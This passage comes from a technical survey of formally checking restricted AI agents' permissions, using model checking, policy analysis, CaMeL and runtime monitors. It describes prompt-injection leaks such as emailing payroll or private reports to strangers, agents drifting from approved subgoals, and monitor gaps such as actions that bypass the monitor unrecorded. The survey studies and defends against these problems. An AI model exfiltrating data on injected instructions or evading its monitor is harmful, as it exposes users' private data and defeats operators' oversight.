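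The IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer tool checks the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account. It counts the request as allowed if Ace's own policy allows it and at least one of the two checks succeeds, unless any of the policies explicitly denies the request.

The tool's model agreed with Amazon's real authorization system on all of the roughly 1,500 combinations of policies and requests that the group tested. The group also found two cases that Amazon's documentation didn't cover correctly. This is good evidence that the model is accurate, although the tests focused on how policies combine and relied on Zelkova to interpret each policy. For a million randomly chosen analysis requests, the median time was 182 milliseconds, and 99 percent finished within 349 milliseconds.

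IAM Access Analyzer, which Amazon launched in 2019, uses Zelkova to answer the broader question of who has access. It can't list every possible request because, as Backes, Berrueco and colleagues explain in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, there are 10¹² possible account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses. Instead, it groups requests that a policy treats alike.

In their example, a policy allows requests from networks A and B, and from organization 2 on any network. It then denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. The policy names two networks and two organizations, so a request's network is A, B or another, and its organization is 1, 2 or another, which gives nine groups of requests.

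| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

Access Analyzer summarizes the five allowed groups in three findings: anyone on network A, anyone in organization 2, and anyone in organization 1 on network B. It starts with all requests in one group and splits a group only where a broader description would be too vague. The policy contains a finite number of values, so the splitting must end if the solver answers each query.

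The findings over-approximate the policy, because they cover every request it allows but may also include some it denies. For instance, "Anyone in organization 2" is too broad because members of that organization can't connect from network B. If the owner accepts all three findings, the policy allows nothing the owner would object to.

Backes and colleagues started with 1,387 policies in real use and kept the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. The tool took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for all but one policy, which took 2,267. For 64 percent of the policies, it reported at most a fifth of the possible findings. It had to search every possibility for only 15 percent.

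These times apply to questions about present access. In Shevrin and Margalit's example, a check of the original policies would correctly show that the administrator can't read the classified files. Finding the five-step route to them requires modeling how requests change policies, which brings back the harder question of future access.

Cedar, a newer policy language from Amazon, leaves out more features. It has no loops or functions that call themselves, so evaluating a policy always ends. It matches text with a simple wildcard instead of regular expressions, a more powerful pattern notation. Its designers chose the remaining features so that a solver can analyze policies precisely. Amazon also uses Cedar to control AI agents in its Bedrock AgentCore service, where a gateway outside the agent checks each tool call against the policies before the call runs.

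Cedar evaluates each request separately. A policy can limit a refund to $500, but an agent could still issue a hundred $500 refunds unless the application gives Cedar data on the earlier ones. Proving that the policy never allows a refund over $500 therefore doesn't limit the total the agent can pay out.

### Decidable, finite and small

Restricting access can make an undecidable question decidable, make an infinite set of possibilities finite, or make a large set smaller. People often treat these gains as the same when they claim that restrictions "shrink" an agent's behavior.

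Restrictions can make a safety question decidable even when they leave infinitely many possibilities. Subjects in the take-grant model can keep creating new items and so produce unlimited graphs, but safety can still be tested quickly. Access Analyzer can cover an enormous number of requests by sorting them into a few groups. Both methods work because the rules are simple enough for one check to cover many possibilities.

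A search through a finite number of possibilities will eventually end, but it may take too long to be practical. Banning creation in the earlier example still left 2²⁰⁰⁰ matrices. Reducing the rights from four to two would cut that to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, still far too many to check one at a time. With only 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be about a million matrices, few enough for a computer to search.

Reducing the number of permissions by itself achieves only this last kind of gain. The Turing machine that Harrison and colleagues built starts with one subject that has three rights over itself, and its commands add all the other subjects and rights. The safety question can therefore be undecidable for an agent with only three permissions, if they let it create other agents and pass on rights under complicated rules. If an agent has 10,000 permissions to read files but nobody in the system can create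 subjects or change permissions, an analyst can find every right the agent could ever have by reading its row of the matrix.

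## How much of a restricted agent's behavior has been checked exhaustively?

Researchers have exhaustively checked only small models of restricted agents. In the work covered here, the longest complete search follows an agent with six tools for eight events, and the largest model built from distinct states has 691. Some proofs cover runs of any length, but each establishes one kind of property and relies on assumptions about the tools. None of these results can be converted into a percentage of what a real agent might do, because each check is exhaustive only within its model.

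### Checking the mail agent

*Model checking* is an automated search through every state a model of a system can reach. The mail agent with five tools (search mail, read a message, send a message, list files and read a file) is small enough to check by hand. Suppose we want to know whether a stranger can ever receive the firm's payroll.

The model contains two files, the budget and the payroll, and two addresses, the accountant's and a "stranger" that stands for every other address. The analyst first decides what a state records. Four yes-or-no facts are enough here: whether the agent has read the budget, whether it has read the payroll, whether the accountant has the budget totals, and whether a stranger may have the payroll.

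Next, the analyst lists the permitted calls and what each one changes. Each call is a *transition* from one state to another or back to the same state.

| Call | Effect on the state |
|---|---|
| Search mail, read a message, or list files | None |
| Read the budget | The agent has read the budget |
| Read the payroll | The agent has read the payroll |
| Send to the accountant | The accountant has the totals, if the agent has read the budget |
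| Send to a stranger | The stranger may have the payroll, if the agent has read it |

The last two rows over-approximate, because they assume that a message contains everything the agent has read so far.

As before, the analysis assumes that the agent may choose any permitted call, so the checker tries all seven from every state. Reading a message therefore doesn't change the analysis, even if the message contains a prompt injection.

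The search starts with all four facts false. From there, one call can lead to either of two new states, one where the agent has read the budget and one where it has read the payroll. If it has read the payroll, sending to a stranger leads to a forbidden state. The checker then stops and reports the route to that state, "read the payroll, send to a stranger". The operator can use this route, called a *counterexample*, to see which calls to restrict.

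If the checker continues instead, it finds nine states and 63 transitions, after which every call leads to a state it has already seen. The nine states therefore cover runs of any length, whereas there are 282 million possible sequences of ten calls. The table shows how different restrictions change the model.

| Restriction | States | Transitions | Can a stranger get the payroll? | Can the accountant get the totals? |
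|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 63 | Yes | Yes |
| No tool for listing files | 9 | 54 | Yes | Yes |
| Send only to the accountant | 6 | 36 | No | Yes |
| No messages to strangers after reading the payroll | 6 | 39 | No | Yes |
| Read files only in the Budgets folder | 3 | 18 | No | Yes |
| No tool for sending | 4 | 20 | No | No |

Removing the file-listing tool eliminates nine transitions but no states, and the counterexample still works. Removing the sending tool protects the payroll but makes the task impossible, so an analyst should also check that the agent can still reach a state where the task is done.

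The answers can be wrong if the list of effects is incomplete. For example, if the user's mailbox contains an email with the payroll, an agent limited to the Budgets folder can leak the payroll by reading that email and writing to a stranger. Checking the three-state model would not have found this leak. Letting the agent email only the accountant would still prevent it.

Someone also has to write the property in a formal language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated ordinary descriptions into a planning language, and only 25 to 34 percent of the translations had the right meaning. If the translation is wrong, the checker may correctly prove a property the operator didn't ask for.

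### Eight events with six tools

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues searched a model of Agenra's report agent, which can read a private report, produce a public version, look up a recipient's record, extract the address, read other content and send mail. The property they checked requires every message to come from the redaction step, go to Alice's address and have a reviewer's approval, and it allows the agent only one attempt to send.

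With a limit of four or five events, the search found no violation, but it also found no run that delivered the report, because the shortest delivery takes six events, including the approval. The group calls such a result *vacuous*. At the largest limit, eight events, the search took 12.3 million steps and again found no violation. This search covered a normal delivery plus two more events.

The result is unusually well supported within those limits. The search uses the same compiled functions as the monitor that checks live calls, so what those functions allow is the same in the model as in the monitor. The group also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that a completed search visits every state the model can reach within the limit.

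The main gap is that real tools, such as a mail service, could return responses the search didn't cover. The group ran a local test service, recorded what it returned for every combination of stored values the agent could pass, and included errors and one kind of failed delivery. The simulated reviewer approves every message, which tests the other rules harder but doesn't represent a real reviewer.

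A policy can also lack a rule that the task needs. The group's first policy allowed any public text to go to Alice, whether or not it came from the report. When they replayed calls recorded during trials with language models, that policy allowed five messages whose text had not come from the redaction step. A new rule about the text's origin blocked all five. But the new rule still allows an attacker's text if the agent first passes it through the redaction step. Blocking that requires another rule limiting what the redaction step may take as input.

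In those trials, an unprotected agent based on the Qwen language model sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacks. Agenra and a simple hand-written guard each reduced this to zero. The agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks under attack, with or without protection. Agenra's advantage over the simple guard is that the search and proofs also cover attacks that nobody tried.

### When a wider permission breaks a task

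Agenra's permissions have usage limits, which makes changing them harder than it looks. Suppose an agent must delete files A and B once each. Its first permission allows one deletion of B, and its second allows one deletion of A. The monitor counts each deletion against the first permission that allows it and has uses left, so the agent can delete A and then B.

If the operator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission and leaves one that covers only A. The agent can then no longer delete A and then B, but it can delete A twice, which the operator never wanted. Counting the requests allowed at the start wouldn't reveal the problem, because both versions allow the same two, deleting A and deleting B.

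Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker to certify that a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls the old one did. They wrote 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of four permissions. An independently written program enumerated every permitted sequence, which showed that 21 revisions kept all the old sequences and 30 lost at least one. The checker certified all 21 and none of the 30.

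It certified 16 of the 21 from their structure. For example, raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list never blocks a sequence the old policy allowed. For the other five, it compared the usage counters under the old and new policies and confirmed that the new policy could match every charge the old one allowed. The certificates cover sequences of any finite length. They also cover any message body, because the permissions don't depend on what a message contains.

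These certificates guard against giving an agent too little access, but not against harm. The checker certifies raising the report agent's limit from one message to two because every old sequence is still allowed, even though the agent can now send a second message. In a smaller test, the checker certified five changed policies, four of which allowed a forbidden sequence.

The group wrote nearly all the revisions, so the perfect score doesn't show how the checker would handle typical changes to real policies. One change came from Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps, which raised its free allowance from five messages to ten, and the checker certified it. In a model with two chats, the number of permitted sequences rose from 63 to 2,047, including all 63 old ones. Unlike the model, the real Dyad returns a message to the allowance when sending fails and resets the allowance after a time.

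### An agent that changes its plan

An agent on a long task often invents subgoals, which may lead it away from what the user approved. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats each one as a request for permission. The user first approves a structured description of the task, including the permitted sequences of actions, the resources the agent may use and the states it must never reach. When the agent proposes a subgoal, it must list the action sequences that might follow. A checker accepts the subgoal only if those sequences stay within what remains of the approved task, and a monitor checks each action again before it runs.

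One of their examples is an agent repairing a failed software deployment. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software, and it may direct live traffic to the selected version, but someone must review an unreviewed version before the agent directs traffic to it. An allowlist that ignores earlier actions cannot distinguish a request to direct traffic before the review from the same request afterward, so it has to allow both or block both. To enforce the rule, a checker needs to store only whether the selected version is unreviewed and whether the review has happened.

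Zhu and Wang searched a model of their system that covers creating, combining and delegating subgoals, as well as policy changes that invalidate earlier approvals. The search found 340 states, 419 transitions and no violations. They then introduced 13 defects, such as ignoring the order of actions, one at a time. The search found a counterexample for each, which is good evidence that it would have detected those mistakes in the original model.

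Although the model is large, most of its states allow almost no choice of next step. It averages about 1.2 transitions per state, compared with seven in the unrestricted mail agent. The search starts from 13 prepared proposals, of which the checker should accept four. This search tests the approval procedure thoroughly but doesn't represent an agent that can call any of its tools at any time.

The comparison with an allowlist comes from a separate test, for which Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version follows the approved task and the other drifts from it.

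| Check | Drifting tasks that reached a forbidden state (of 48) | Drifting tasks that ran to the end without being stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 33 | 44 |
| Inspection of the final state | 33 | 11 |
| Check of past actions and planned sequences | 0 | 11 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |

All four checks allowed every legitimate task. Inspecting the final state caught all 33 violations, but only after they had happened. Considering past and planned actions was enough to prevent them. The full system also stopped the 11 remaining tasks. Five of these used resources outside their scope, five relied on outdated approvals, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence.

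Zhu and Wang wrote the tasks to contain such violations, so the 33 failures don't estimate how often allowlists fail in practice. The 48 pairs have only 25 distinct structures, and half of the pairs take their general shape from public benchmarks. The runs followed scripts, without a language model making the decisions.

### Asking the model in every state

The searches described so far leave open which action the language model will choose. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, instead prompt the model for its action in each state. Their tool describes the state in the prompt, reads the answer as an action and adds the states that action can lead to. It repeats this until it finds no new states, then gives the result to Storm, a model checker that calculates exact probabilities.

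The tests covered five small open models on three simple games. In Frozen Lake, one of the games, an agent tries to cross a grid of 16 icy squares without falling into any of four holes. Each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.

| Game | Bad outcome | Probability across models | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Running out of fuel | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 6–11 | 5–34 seconds |
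| Frozen Lake | Falling into the water | 0–0.98 | 4–17 | 0.5 seconds to over 4 hours |
| Stock market | Losing all money and stocks | 0–0.15 | 48–691 | 8–678 seconds |

One stock market run is missing from the ranges because it had not finished after five hours.

Mistral got the perfect score in Frozen Lake, but it reached only four squares and could never get to the goal, which is at least six moves from the start. Its four states and ten transitions are what we would expect if it always answered "up" and slid back and forth along the top row. As with the mail agent that can't send, avoiding the bad outcome means little unless the agent can also finish its task.

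This method ignores actions that the model wouldn't take, so it avoids the false alarms that come from leaving the choice of action open. But it depends on two severe restrictions. The model must be *memoryless*, meaning that it sees only the current state, and it must always give the same answer to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seed. The result applies only to that model with that prompt and seed, so changing any of them requires repeating the check.

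Querying the model is also slow. The longest Frozen Lake run took about 15 minutes per state because it queried a model that reasons at length for each one. Agenra's search took about 80,000 steps a second because it never called a language model. For the mail agent, each new email would create a new prompt, and nobody could query the model on every possible email.

### Proof instead of search

Some properties can be proved from the restrictions for runs of every length. The simplest is Agenra's limit of one message. The monitor adds one to a counter before each attempt to send, so failed attempts also count, and it refuses further attempts once the counter reaches the limit. No run can include a second attempt, so the search to eight events adds nothing for this property.

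Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove a similar result for private data. Each value carries a label, such as Public or Confidential, and a new value takes the most restrictive label among the values used to make it. If the agent combines the redacted summary with the original report, the result is Confidential and the monitor blocks it from being sent. Only an approved step, such as redaction, can lower a label, so no message can contain anything from the report that hasn't gone through such a step. The proof requires that tools declare every value they use and that redaction actually removes the secrets, since changing a label doesn't remove them.

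*CaMeL*, a prompt injection defense by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates trusted control flow from untrusted data, as Zhu and Wang summarize it. It uses the user's request to plan the task's steps before it reads any email. For the budget task, the steps might be to find the file, add up the totals and send them to the accountant. An injected instruction in an email can change a value that a step uses, but it can't add a step that forwards the inbox. CaMeL also tags values with *capabilities*, which record where a value came from and who may receive it, and checks them before each tool call.

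The restriction rules out some legitimate tasks. In Progent's example of a to-do list sent by email, the steps are in the untrusted text, so the system can't decide on them beforehand. CaMeL's checks don't include usage limits. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues implemented the report task with CaMeL's policy engine and had to add their own code for the message limit, the recipient and the approval. With those additions, their implementation agreed with Agenra in all 416 test cases.

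Fixing the agent's steps in advance also makes model checking easier. *CaMeLoT*, a system that builds on CaMeL, turns the agent's plan into a finite set of states and checks rules about the order of events before the plan runs. Zhu and Wang point out that its description doesn't explicitly cover rechecking the plan if the agent changes it partway through.

*Tracked capabilities* use a programming language's type checker for a similar purpose. A capability is a value that gives code access to a resource, such as a file or a mail account. The agent writes a program instead of calling tools one at a time, and the type of each function lists the capabilities it may use. If the type of a function that adds up the totals lists the budget file but no mail account, and the function contains code that sends a message, the type checker rejects the program before it runs. The guarantee holds for every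 input and for loops of any length.

This approach is a stricter version of Miller and Shapiro's `cat` example, in which the program needs access only to the files it receives. It works only if code must receive every capability from other code. A language feature that bypasses the type checker, or a library function that secretly opens a network connection, would defeat it. The type checker also doesn't check whether a function uses its capabilities well, so a function that is allowed to write to the accountant can still send the wrong totals.

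### Checking a run afterwards

*Runtime verification* checks one run against formal rules, as it happens or from a record. It takes much less computation than searching a model because it examines only one sequence. If a log records that the mail agent listed the files, read the budget and wrote to the accountant, the run broke no rule, but we can't tell from the log whether the agent could have sent the payroll to a stranger.

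Zhu and Wang wrote a separate program that replays the records of their 96 test runs without using the monitor's decision code. Its results matched every record. They also altered the records in 2,692 ways, such as by changing the order of actions, and the program rejected all of them. In 1,631 of these cases they had recalculated the checksums, so the program had to detect errors in the events themselves. This is good evidence that the program can detect false records of these kinds, though it can't detect an action that bypassed the monitor and left no record.

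Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring agents as they run the most mature way to enforce safety rules on them. They cite a study of household agents in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 percent, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

### What the checks covered

| Work | Restriction | Size | Property | Outside the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
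| Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, search | Six tools, one message, fixed sources for the text and address | 12.3 million steps, up to eight events | Every message is redacted, approved and addressed to Alice | Longer runs, undeclared effects, unexpected tool results |
| Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, revisions | A limit on the use of each permission | 51 revisions | The new policy allows every old sequence | Whether the new policy is safe |
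| Zhu and Wang | New subgoals must stay within the approved task | 340 states, 419 transitions | No forbidden state | Actions that bypass the monitor, errors in describing the task |
| Gross and colleagues | No memory, same answer every time | 4–691 states | Probability of a bad outcome | Other models, prompts and seeds |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps | No search | Data goes only to permitted recipients | Wrong values within the planned steps |
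| Tracked capabilities | Code can use only the capabilities it receives | No search | Code can't use a resource missing from its type | Misuse of permitted resources, unchecked libraries |

The sizes aren't comparable across rows. Agenra's search counts each point in each history separately, so it can count the same situation many times, while Gross and colleagues count each state once. The 340 states also include records of approvals, which the other models mostly lack.

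Dantas and colleagues looked for an approach that never approves an unsafe plan, never rejects a safe one, works on large tasks, captures what the user meant and still lets the agent finish its work. None of the 38 studies they reviewed achieved all five. The checks in the table mostly can't handle large tasks, and a person has to make sure that the formal rules match what the user meant.

### Does tighter access make checking easier?

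Two of these studies include measurements that bear on whether a restricted agent is easier to check. The reduction in effort ranges from almost none to large, depending on what the restriction removes.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues ran the eight-event search with a limit of one message and again with a limit of two. The tighter limit removed only 36 of 12,334,747 steps and saved about 3 percent of the time, but it made the difference between a safe system and one that can send a second message. They also compared three smaller models with deliberately weakened versions:

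| Task | States, weakened policy | States, original policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a report | 452 | 416 |
| Paying a supplier | 78 | 54 |
| Assigning an issue | 78 | 54 |

The original policies passed the check and had 8 to 31 percent fewer states than the weakened ones, which all failed. Checking took 81 to 86 milliseconds in every case, so the smaller models saved no meaningful time.

Limiting what the agent can read had a clearer effect. In another test, the group capped the search at 2,000 steps. The search ran out of steps at a limit of five events when the agent could read eight sources of data, and at six events when it could read four. Halving the number of sources therefore let the search go one event further.

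Zhu and Wang timed how long their checker took to judge one proposed subgoal as they varied one feature at a time.

| Feature | Smaller value | Larger value | Increase in median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources the subgoal may use | 4 | 256 | 1.5 times |
| Action sequences that might follow | 4 | 256 | 140 times |
| Conditions that must hold at every step | 4 | 256 | 147 times |
| Orders in which six subgoals can run | 1 | 720 | 9.3 times |

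Cutting the permitted resources from 256 to 4 reduced checking time by only about a third, because the checker compares two lists. Cutting the possible sequences by the same factor reduced it by over 99 percent. Some restrictions make checking slower (third row), because the checker must test each added condition at every step. The slowest of these checks took about 25 milliseconds. The tests used artificial tasks on one computer, and the checker rejects any subgoal with more than 256 possible sequences, so the figures don't show how checking time would grow for larger agents.

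For long tasks, it matters more whether the checker treats different histories as the same state. Agenra's search does not, because Agenra gives every result its own identity so that it can check where each message came from. If the search grew as much from eight events to ten as it did from six to eight, searching ten events would take over two billion steps and about eight hours. The mail agent's model avoids this growth because its rules depend only on whether something has happened, not on when or how often, so reading the budget five times leads to the same state as reading it once.
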